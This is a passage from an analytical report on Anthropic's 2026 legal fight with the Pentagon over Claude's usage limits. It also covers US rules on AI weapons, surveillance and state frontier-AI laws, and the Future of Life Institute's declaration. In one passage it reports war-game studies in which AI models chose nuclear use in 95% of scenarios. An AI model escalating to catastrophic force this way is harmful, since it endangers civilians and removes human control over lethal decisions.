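The security and speech parts of Katsas's opinion are also hard to reconcile. He treated what Anthropic trains into Claude as the source of the security danger, but on speech he treated the contract term that Anthropic refused as the reason for the designation. Signing the term would not have removed the danger, as the government's lawyers had in effect admitted to Lin. His two conclusions are consistent only if the refusal was a sign of how Anthropic would train later versions, which is possible but is a prediction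 about the company's conduct.

Anthropic won its notice argument under section 3252 and lost it under FASCSA, although only FASCSA normally requires notice. The results differed because Lin applied the Constitution directly and saw no emergency, whereas Katsas accepted the Pentagon's need for speed. Katsas's harmless-error argument is the weaker part of his reasoning. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", so his refusal to change his mind in June is weak evidence that a hearing before the announcement would not have changed it. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit itself had declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

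Hegseth did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, which made Lin's case under section 3252 easier to decide. Still, she wanted evidence that he had thought about alternatives, while Katsas accepted a good reason for not examining them in detail.

### The request for a rehearing and the position in December

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's.

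"Virtually unchecked" is somewhat too strong. FASCSA applies only to information technology, and the secretary must still make written findings that the D.C. Circuit can review. A company with clear proof that officials acted because of its speech could still win. But if the definition of risk covers any supplier that limits its own product, the remaining check is the requirement that a designation be necessary for national security, and judges defer most on that question. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it leaves contractors more uncertain.

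Courts grant few requests of this kind. Morse (2026) nevertheless wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for prediction, but they show that a win before three judges of this court isn't always final. The other judges could also adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent.

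The California case is less certain. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At both sides' request, that court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would need a new appeal to overturn the judgment. It had 60 days to file one, and it is unclear whether it did.

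In December 2026, Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's purchases of covered technology. Even if the full court had agreed by then to rehear the case, that alone would not have lifted the FASCSA designation. Lin's ruling let agencies outside the Pentagon use Claude again and let military contractors deal with Anthropic in their other business.

Neither court decided whether the military may use fully autonomous weapons or whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces what Lin wrote in March about the parties' disagreement over who should decide which uses of AI are safe: "This public policy question is not for this Court to answer." Katsas called the technology's potential for misuse obvious, but he ruled only on whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. Even if Anthropic won completely, the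 Pentagon could still put another company's model in an autonomous weapon, as far as the law allows, and a complete victory for the Pentagon would not legalize any surveillance that was illegal before.

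## Which American rules on AI existed in March 2026

A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does, and neither court had to decide what limits the law sets. The United States had no general federal AI law in March 2026, but older laws, Pentagon policy, presidential orders, state laws and purchasing terms all set rules for AI. These rules differ in what they forbid and in who can change them.

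### Federal statutes and older law

Congress had passed several laws about AI, mostly to promote it or organize the government's use of it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and puts no duties on AI companies. The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. No federal statute required a developer to test a powerful model, report an accident with it or get permission to build it.

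President Biden had partly filled this gap in October 2023 with an executive order that made developers of the largest models share their safety test results with the government. It used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a much milder one, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI.

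Many more laws apply to AI without mentioning it. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, which include lying about a chatbot or any other product. States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce. An employer who uses software to reject job applicants is still subject to anti-discrimination laws.

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker, often without proving carelessness. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is less certain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge allowed the claim only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas the chatbot expressed. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

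Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 may show whether existing law also covers AI development. California's attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Public Citizen, which had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), they want to stop the development of systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

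### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

No statute barred the military from using autonomous weapons. The main rule was the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further operator input", and a semi-autonomous one as one that is meant to attack only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, 2023). Some homing missiles are semi-autonomous by this definition.

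The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

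Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, was the under secretary for research and engineering in 2026, so his approval was one of the three needed before formal development.

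Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A drone that picks its own targets within a set area could pass the review if the three officials were satisfied with the testing and with the commander's control over where and when it attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate" unclear and for still allowing such weapons to be developed. The vague wording allows for differences in how much time people have to decide. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, while a commander planning a raid may have days. But it also lets the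 Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough. OpenAI's contract has the same problem, because its limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy.

The directive also doesn't cover much of what language models do in war. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably doesn't apply to software that helps people find targets. Court filings made public in June 2026 showed that the military had used a version of Grok in Maven during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. Many people may have shared the work of checking those targets, but the directive sets no minimum time for a check.

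Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Pentagon. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies. The law of war applies to any weapon the United States uses in an armed conflict and forbids attacks that target civilians, but it does not specify whether a person or a machine must tell civilians and soldiers apart.

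Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon set for itself. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the 2023 version, and her successors can replace it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and to report each year on the weapons approved under it, but it has not made the standard itself law. The policy has been fairly stable. CNAS (2023), a defense think tank, noted that the phrase about human judgment did not change in 2023 and had been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. A future secretary who dropped it would face diplomatic consequences, but a supplier could not sue to stop the change.

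### Data that the government can buy

American surveillance law is much more detailed, but most of it applies when the government intercepts communications or demands records, not when it buys them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. A 1986 statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without a legal order. It generally doesn't cover data brokers, which gather similar information from apps and advertisers, so an agency can buy that information from them without such an order.

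The Pentagon has relied on this difference. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for it. The Supreme Court had not ruled on that argument by March 2026. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban most such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Pentagon's intelligence agencies follow internal rules set out in a 2016 manual. They may collect information about Americans only for an authorized mission, and not solely to monitor free speech or other activities the First Amendment protects. But the manual lets them collect publicly available information, including information the public can buy. Buying protesters' location data just to monitor them would break these rules, but buying location data for a whole city to look for foreign spies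 might not, even if the agency then used AI to reconstruct every resident's movements.

Amodei was therefore right about the gap, although some surveillance law does apply. The rules restrict how and why an agency gets data, but they do little to limit how much an AI system may infer from lawfully bought data. The gap matters more as the cost of analysis falls. When people had to read the records, an agency could investigate only a few of the people in them.

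### California and New York on frontier AI

California had the only state law in force in March 2026 that dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act was not yet in force when FLI released the declaration.

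| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
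| Who receives reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. The law protects employees who report dangers.

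SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. California does not approve models before release or set a maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The law also allows companies to drop voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February with a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

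Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions has an equivalent in the law. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so California does not require developers to plan for lawful military use. A state would also find it very hard to regulate how the Pentagon fights, because the Constitution gives the federal government control of national defense.

Other state laws cover more ordinary uses. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The declaration asks for testing on the same subject. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to a legislation-tracking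 firm's figures cited by S&P Global.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump tried to stop the growth of state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard and told officials to challenge "onerous" state laws until Congress passed such a standard. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, must rest on the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Trump's order therefore works through lawsuits, conditions on federal money and requests to regulators.

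**The litigation task force** is a Justice Department group set up in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Its targets were supposed to come partly from a Commerce Department evaluation of state laws, due on 11 March, but the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) wrote in May that Commerce had still not published it. This also delayed the Federal Communications Commission, which the order tells to consider a national reporting standard for AI models within 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws it objects to.

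On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state law Trump had singled out in his order. Colorado passed the law in 2024 and planned to bring it into force on 30 June 2026. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), it requires disclosure and risk reduction from developers of AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or housing. The Justice Department argues that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would make companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

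Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The agreement left the law in place. The constitutional argument against it wouldn't easily apply to SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely argue that forced disclosure violates companies' freedom of speech, an argument Trump's order also mentions.

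**The funding condition** concerns a $42.45 billion program for high-speed internet. About $21 billion was left over after states had planned their construction. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to deny states with onerous AI laws the money not meant for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The implicit legal theory, according to Lawfare, is that the broadband statute lets officials consider a state's AI policy when they judge whether its plans for the money are in the public interest. That theory is a stretch, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on grants to states clearly, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the program in 2021.

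No state had lost money because of the condition by the fall, because officials kept postponing the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency that runs the program had missed its March deadline. In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency said that some of the money would go to homes and businesses still without service, but that it would not issue further guidance right away (Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported on 30 September that states were still waiting and that senators from both parties were pressing for an answer. The delay may have put some pressure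 on states, since none could be sure of its share.

**The legislative framework**, which Trump unveiled in March 2026, was the administration's nonbinding proposal for a national standard. The December order had told its drafters to recommend preempting conflicting state laws, but to leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own purchases and use of AI. Those exceptions do not apply to the task force's lawsuits. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft in June took up part of the idea and would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years while requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks. Congress had not passed a preemption law by December.

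The state laws therefore survived the order's first year. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

### Purchasing terms as rules for other companies

The federal government had no general power to tell AI companies how their models should behave, but it could refuse to buy models that didn't behave as it wanted. A company that sells the same model to all its customers may then change it for all of them to meet the government's requirements.

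Trump set rules for AI through federal purchasing in July 2025, in an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The principles are a condition of sale, so they bind only companies that sell to the government.

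The General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received its letters of designation. The clause would have required suppliers to give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden their own safety policies, as the law firm Baker Botts explained. It would have extended something close to the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies.

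The heading of the clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is dated February, so officials had probably begun writing it before the rupture, even though the timing suggests a response to Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the dispute as background to the draft, but GSA may have borrowed the idea from Hegseth's January memo, which had already made "any lawful use" the Pentagon's standard.

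After industry objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In June it published a new draft that scaled back the sweeping license and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

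The final version took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that GSA can use before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time, so suppliers have good reason to avoid anything officials might consider ideological.

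The final clause still overrides any conflicting supplier terms, as Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This override mattered most when the clause also contained a license for any lawful purpose, because almost every usage restriction would have conflicted with that license. Without it, a supplier can argue that a ban on mass surveillance, for example, doesn't conflict with the clause.

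GSA also requires its suppliers to report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government would not impose this kind of reporting through regulation, and no federal statute gives the public a right to the same information.

Hegseth's memo also governed the Pentagon's terms for other suppliers. The Pentagon added Google's Gemini to GenAI.mil, then ChatGPT, then xAI's Grok. Grok was also used in Maven, so at least one of these companies supplied AI for much more than office work. The memo is the best guide to the terms they had to accept, but a negotiated contract can add limits, as OpenAI's does. GSA published its drafts and took public comments, whereas the Pentagon settled its terms with each company.

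### The case for light regulation

Much of the case for light regulation rests on the older laws. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and a judge can apply a general rule against deception to products that no legislator foresaw, whereas a statute written for today's chatbots might fit next year's systems badly. The older laws work well for common injuries that people can trace to a product, but less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth or for harm whose cause only the developer can investigate. They do almost nothing about the Pentagon's disputed uses, because federal law shields the government from most lawsuits over combat and people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data.

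A patchwork of state laws also burdens companies. In his December order, Trump wrote that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. A small company selling hiring software across the country might have to follow Colorado's law and several others that define discrimination or risk differently. The White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*. The burden is smaller than that count suggests, because most bills fail and many of the 145 laws enacted in 2025 cover narrow subjects.

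The start-up argument is much weaker against the frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and New York largely copied California. A better objection is that a strict rule in one large state can govern people in the other 49, who did not elect its legislature, because developers do not train a separate frontier model for each state. S&P Global quotes a letter from two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, who warned that the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator". Congress can fix that by passing a national law, but preempting the states without one would leave no government regulating frontier models.

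Trump also argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and can win only if its companies are free of "cumbersome regulation". A licensing system that delayed each new model by months could plausibly reduce the country's lead over China. But the order gives no estimate of what the existing state laws cost, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would slow a company that spends billions on training. The government's treatment of Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with this argument, because cutting a leading American developer off from federal work burdened it more than anything California had imposed.

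### Where the rules were thin

The United States had many rules that applied to AI in March 2026, so the claim that it had almost none is wrong as a general statement. Fraud, discrimination and many injuries were already illegal or grounds for a lawsuit when AI caused them, and states had passed well over a hundred AI laws in the previous year alone. Companies selling to the government also faced a growing set of detailed contract terms.

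The claim is nearly right for the development of frontier AI. California had the only law in force on frontier AI's catastrophic risks, and it required disclosure but set no limit on risk. No American law prohibited superintelligence, required an off-switch or required developers to get approval before training a model.

The Pentagon had a detailed procedure for autonomous weapons, but it could rewrite that procedure itself, and no fixed legal requirement said that a person must approve an attack. Surveillance law was extensive, but it left the government largely free to buy data in bulk instead of demanding it. Anthropic's restrictions covered both gaps. Accepting "all lawful purposes" would have replaced the company's firm limits with these weaker rules.

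## How organizers and the press linked the declaration to the dispute

In his 27 February statement on the Pentagon's ultimatum, Tegmark said that FLI agreed with Anthropic's two restrictions but wanted Congress rather than a company to impose them. The declaration that FLI released five days later covers many more issues and does not mention the dispute, so journalists had to work out how the two were related.

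### What FLI said

In the statement, which the Future of Life Institute published after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Tegmark called fully autonomous weapons and AI-enabled mass surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty". He commended Anthropic and OpenAI for defending limits on such weapons and surveillance, and called on every other AI company to do the same. But Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon that day, and the institute wrote in its 1 March newsletter that it was unclear how, "if at all", the Pentagon would respect OpenAI's limits.

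Tegmark mainly wanted lawmakers to write both limits into law instead of leaving them to "a company's internal policy". He also went further than Anthropic by calling for the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to such weapons because he considered current models too unreliable, a concern that could fade as the models improve. Tegmark agreed that today's AI is unpredictable and brittle, but argued that even weapons that worked well would endanger the United States, because they could escalate a conflict by accident and cheap copies would spread to adversaries and armed groups.

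In the press release of 4 March, Hardin presented the declaration as a response to Silicon Valley. He quoted Aguirre, who called the pro-human movement an "immune response" to Silicon Valley and accused AI companies of harming children and concentrating power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Only Toscano, of the Institute for Family Studies, criticized the federal government, and he objected to its work with Silicon Valley, not to its treatment of Anthropic.

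FLI may have left Anthropic out because it wrote much of the release before the rupture. It may also have had a political reason. Allen told Nguyen that opinions of AI models had split along party lines, with Grok as the "based" AI and Anthropic as the "woke" one. He thought the labels were meaningless, but the president did not. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) quotes Trump calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company. Praising Anthropic at the launch would have meant asking Bannon's and Beck's audiences to side with the company against Trump.

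The Future of Life Institute kept the two subjects apart in its newsletter of 1 April, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, even though Anthropic had by then sued and won its first injunction. The lead item is about the declaration. A separate item on military AI covers opposition to AI-planned strikes in the Iran war and newspaper editorials calling for a global agreement on autonomous weapons. Neither item mentions Anthropic.

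### The argument for law over company policy

Tegmark moved from the two limits to the need for a law in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Some uses of AI are unacceptable.
2. A company's refusal to allow them is not secure, because the government can override it and the company can reverse it.
3. If one company refuses, a rival can supply the same service.
4. Therefore only law protects the public.

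Others had reached the same conclusion before Tegmark's statement, so the argument did not originate with FLI's coalition, and it does not depend on the declaration. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) objected on 20 February, in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, that a defense secretary and a chief executive were negotiating rules that Congress should write. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro 2026), from a think tank whose funders include corporations, made a similar case on 26 February. Even Amodei had told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune.

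Most people would rule out some uses of AI, but they disagree about whether these two uses are unacceptable. Tegmark called the limits "overwhelmingly popular" without giving figures. Quinnipiac's March poll had found Americans almost evenly split on the broader question of military surveillance with AI. Rozenshtein thought intelligence agencies might need AI analysis of public information to find real threats, and asked whether autonomous weapons could sometimes reduce both civilian and military casualties.

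In its March newsletter, FLI pointed to war games that King's College London had run with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios. This result is a good reason to keep them away from decisions about nuclear war, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were not arguing about those decisions. The result is weaker evidence about a drone with a narrow task and no nuclear weapons.

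Rozenshtein's version of the argument is easier to defend because people need only agree that elected legislators should decide, not that the uses are wrong. He compared Anthropic's position to Lockheed Martin selling the military a fighter jet and then telling it which missions to fly. He also asked readers to imagine a different president in 2029 and a supplier that refuses to let its AI support civil rights enforcement, a refusal that people who cheered Anthropic's might not welcome.

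A company can reverse its own commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its central safety pledge in the week of the ultimatum. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, who explained to TIME that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic did keep its two restrictions, even though doing so hurt it badly. The dropped pledge shows only that nothing outside the company required it to keep them.

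There is less evidence that the government can override a refusal. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic but never did. The government penalized Anthropic for refusing but did not force it to allow either use of Claude. The penalties may still make the next company less willing to refuse, especially since the D.C. Circuit upheld one of them in September.

Of the steps in the argument, events after February best support the claim that a rival can step in. Rozenshtein had predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put products from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their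 AI* (2026). DW reported that the Pentagon left Anthropic out and said the technology was for "lawful operational use".

Some of the eight suppliers mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so not all of them could replace Claude. "Unconstrained" may also be too strong, since OpenAI negotiated limits, though their effect is disputed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* noted that skeptics thought OpenAI's amended wording vague enough to allow domestic surveillance. In the next issue, the Center wrote that the contract "allows autonomous kill chains", meaning that AI could carry out an attack from choosing the target to striking it. That overstates what the published clause permits, because the clause forbids this where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

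Tegmark called for all AI companies to follow Anthropic, which could also have stopped a rival from replacing it. If every capable supplier had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier. But each company would have had a reason to allow those uses, because the one that did would get the contracts.

Anthropic had refused a contract that allowed all lawful uses, so a demand that "law" protect the public invites the reply that the law was the problem. Common Cause (2026), a group that campaigns for accountable government, made a similar argument to Congress before the deadline. It argued that Hegseth's rejection of the two limits implied they were inconsistent with his reading of the law, and asked why he would not simply commit to avoiding both uses. His refusal does not prove that he thought both uses were legal, because he could have considered them illegal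 and still objected to a supplier writing the rule.

Supporters of new legislation also disagreed about how much existing law covered. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, wrote that American law already restricts mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology told the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI surveillance. These claims can both be true, because a rule may restrict a practice without preventing it. But PauseAI's concession weakens its use of the dispute as proof of a "regulatory black hole". PauseAI mainly objects that no regulation stops companies from building dangerous systems, which was not what the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about.

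PauseAI misquoted Amodei, writing that he had called Anthropic's AI "incompatible with democratic values". In his statement of 26 February, Amodei used those words to describe mass domestic surveillance.

A new law could also make things worse if Congress expressly authorized the government to buy and analyze Americans' data in bulk. The practice would then be harder to challenge in court than it is now, when Congress hasn't addressed it. Tegmark's argument therefore supports only certain laws, and he had to hope that the people in power would pass one. FLI's newsletter gave reason to doubt they would, reporting that the White House was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would only have made large AI developers publish safety plans on risks such as encouraging self-harm.

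Weingarten had an answer to this, though she was talking about AI rules in general. She told Nguyen that if the government won't act, "the people have to force the government to do it", starting with a statement of principles. By that reasoning, the coalition's size is part of the argument for a law. But a law that a reluctant Congress passes under pressure could still be full of exceptions, and someone would have to check that the Pentagon obeyed it on classified networks. Rozenshtein suggested reporting requirements for this purpose, along with conditions on what the military may buy and what companies must build into the systems they sell to it.

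The word "only" in the last step is therefore too strong. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the strongest limit available, and a company can refuse a use while asking for a law against it, as Amodei did. A statute would do more, because it would bind the Pentagon no matter which supplier it chose or who led the department.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that Americans' privacy depended on contract talks between companies and the government, both of which had "spotty track records" on civil liberties. More than two dozen former defense and intelligence officials, academics and technology experts asked Congress for clear policies on AI in domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*.

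### How journalists framed the launch

News coverage of the declaration emphasized the dispute much less than these arguments did. The table compares three accounts of the launch with PauseAI's essay on the dispute.

| Source | Main subject | Mentions the dispute? | Mentions a lack of rules? | Link between dispute and declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, in The Verge | A political resistance to AI companies | Yes, near the end | Yes | Illustration |
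| Agence France-Presse, in Dawn | A pushback against Silicon Valley | No | No | None |
| Center for AI Safety | Automation of war and office work, then the declaration | Yes, in a separate item | No | Coincidence |
| PauseAI | A "regulatory black hole" | Yes | Yes | None; leaves out the declaration |

Nguyen came closest to linking the declaration to the dispute. She blamed the Trump administration's "aggressive deregulation" for giving AI companies more power, and quoted Aguirre's view that the government wanted them unrestrained. She mentioned the Pentagon only near the end, in a list of recent events that also included the killing of Iran's supreme leader with the help of Anthropic's tools and new reports of AI layoffs. The list led into a prediction by Minsky, of the Progressive Democrats of America, that nobody on the left or right would oppose the declaration. Nguyen presented the dispute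 as one more reason for the public to worry about AI, not as the reason the coalition wrote the declaration.

She also wrote, five days before Anthropic sued, that the fight had "resolved".

Agence France-Presse did not mention the dispute. Its reporter quoted Tegmark on companies that want to build superintelligence able to "replace every human job", and described the signatories and the advertising campaign. The story listed some of the declaration's demands, including criminal liability for executives, but did not discuss which laws already existed. NBC News put the "unlikely group" of supporters in its headline. That was a natural angle for a general audience, since Bannon and Rice appearing on the same list was newsworthy regardless of the Pentagon dispute.

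The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, covered both subjects in one issue of its newsletter but did not connect them. In an item on warfare, it cites an estimate that Maven lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, then describes Anthropic's refusal. Later in the issue, it describes the declaration as a "new open letter" against replacing people and rushing AI development.

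None of these accounts attributes the declaration to the dispute. Nguyen did at least one of the interviews for her article on Thursday 26 February, the day before Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties, which is further evidence against a causal link. It fits the other signs that FLI had planned the launch before then, although the ultimatum was already public and FLI may have welcomed the timing.

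The dispute fairly illustrates why AI needs binding rules. One supplier's limits lasted only until the customer found other suppliers, and the public had no say in either decision. The dispute is a weaker argument for this particular declaration, which is mostly about what companies may build and sell. In February, the government was refusing limits that a company had asked for. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to restrain the Pentagon as well as AI companies, as Tegmark had asked in his separate statement.

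## What the campaign and Congress did afterwards

After the launch, FLI campaigned mostly for rules on AI companies, not on the Pentagon. By December, members of Congress had proposed several strict AI bills, but none had passed.

### From the advertisements to the Assembly

FLI's advertising campaign began in five states, with a six- or seven-figure sum for each. Hardin noted that several of them were considering new AI laws. In the ads, FLI praised manual work and argued that "the hands who built this country must build what comes next", but did not explain the declaration's principles. The campaign's announced maximum of $8 million was small compared with what political committees later spent on AI in that year's elections.

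The campaign had an early practical result in Florida, which was not among the five states. On 9 March, Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This was five days after the launch, so the state and FLI had probably been talking before it. The measures help people after a chatbot has caused harm, whereas the declaration would stop companies from selling products that exploit children.

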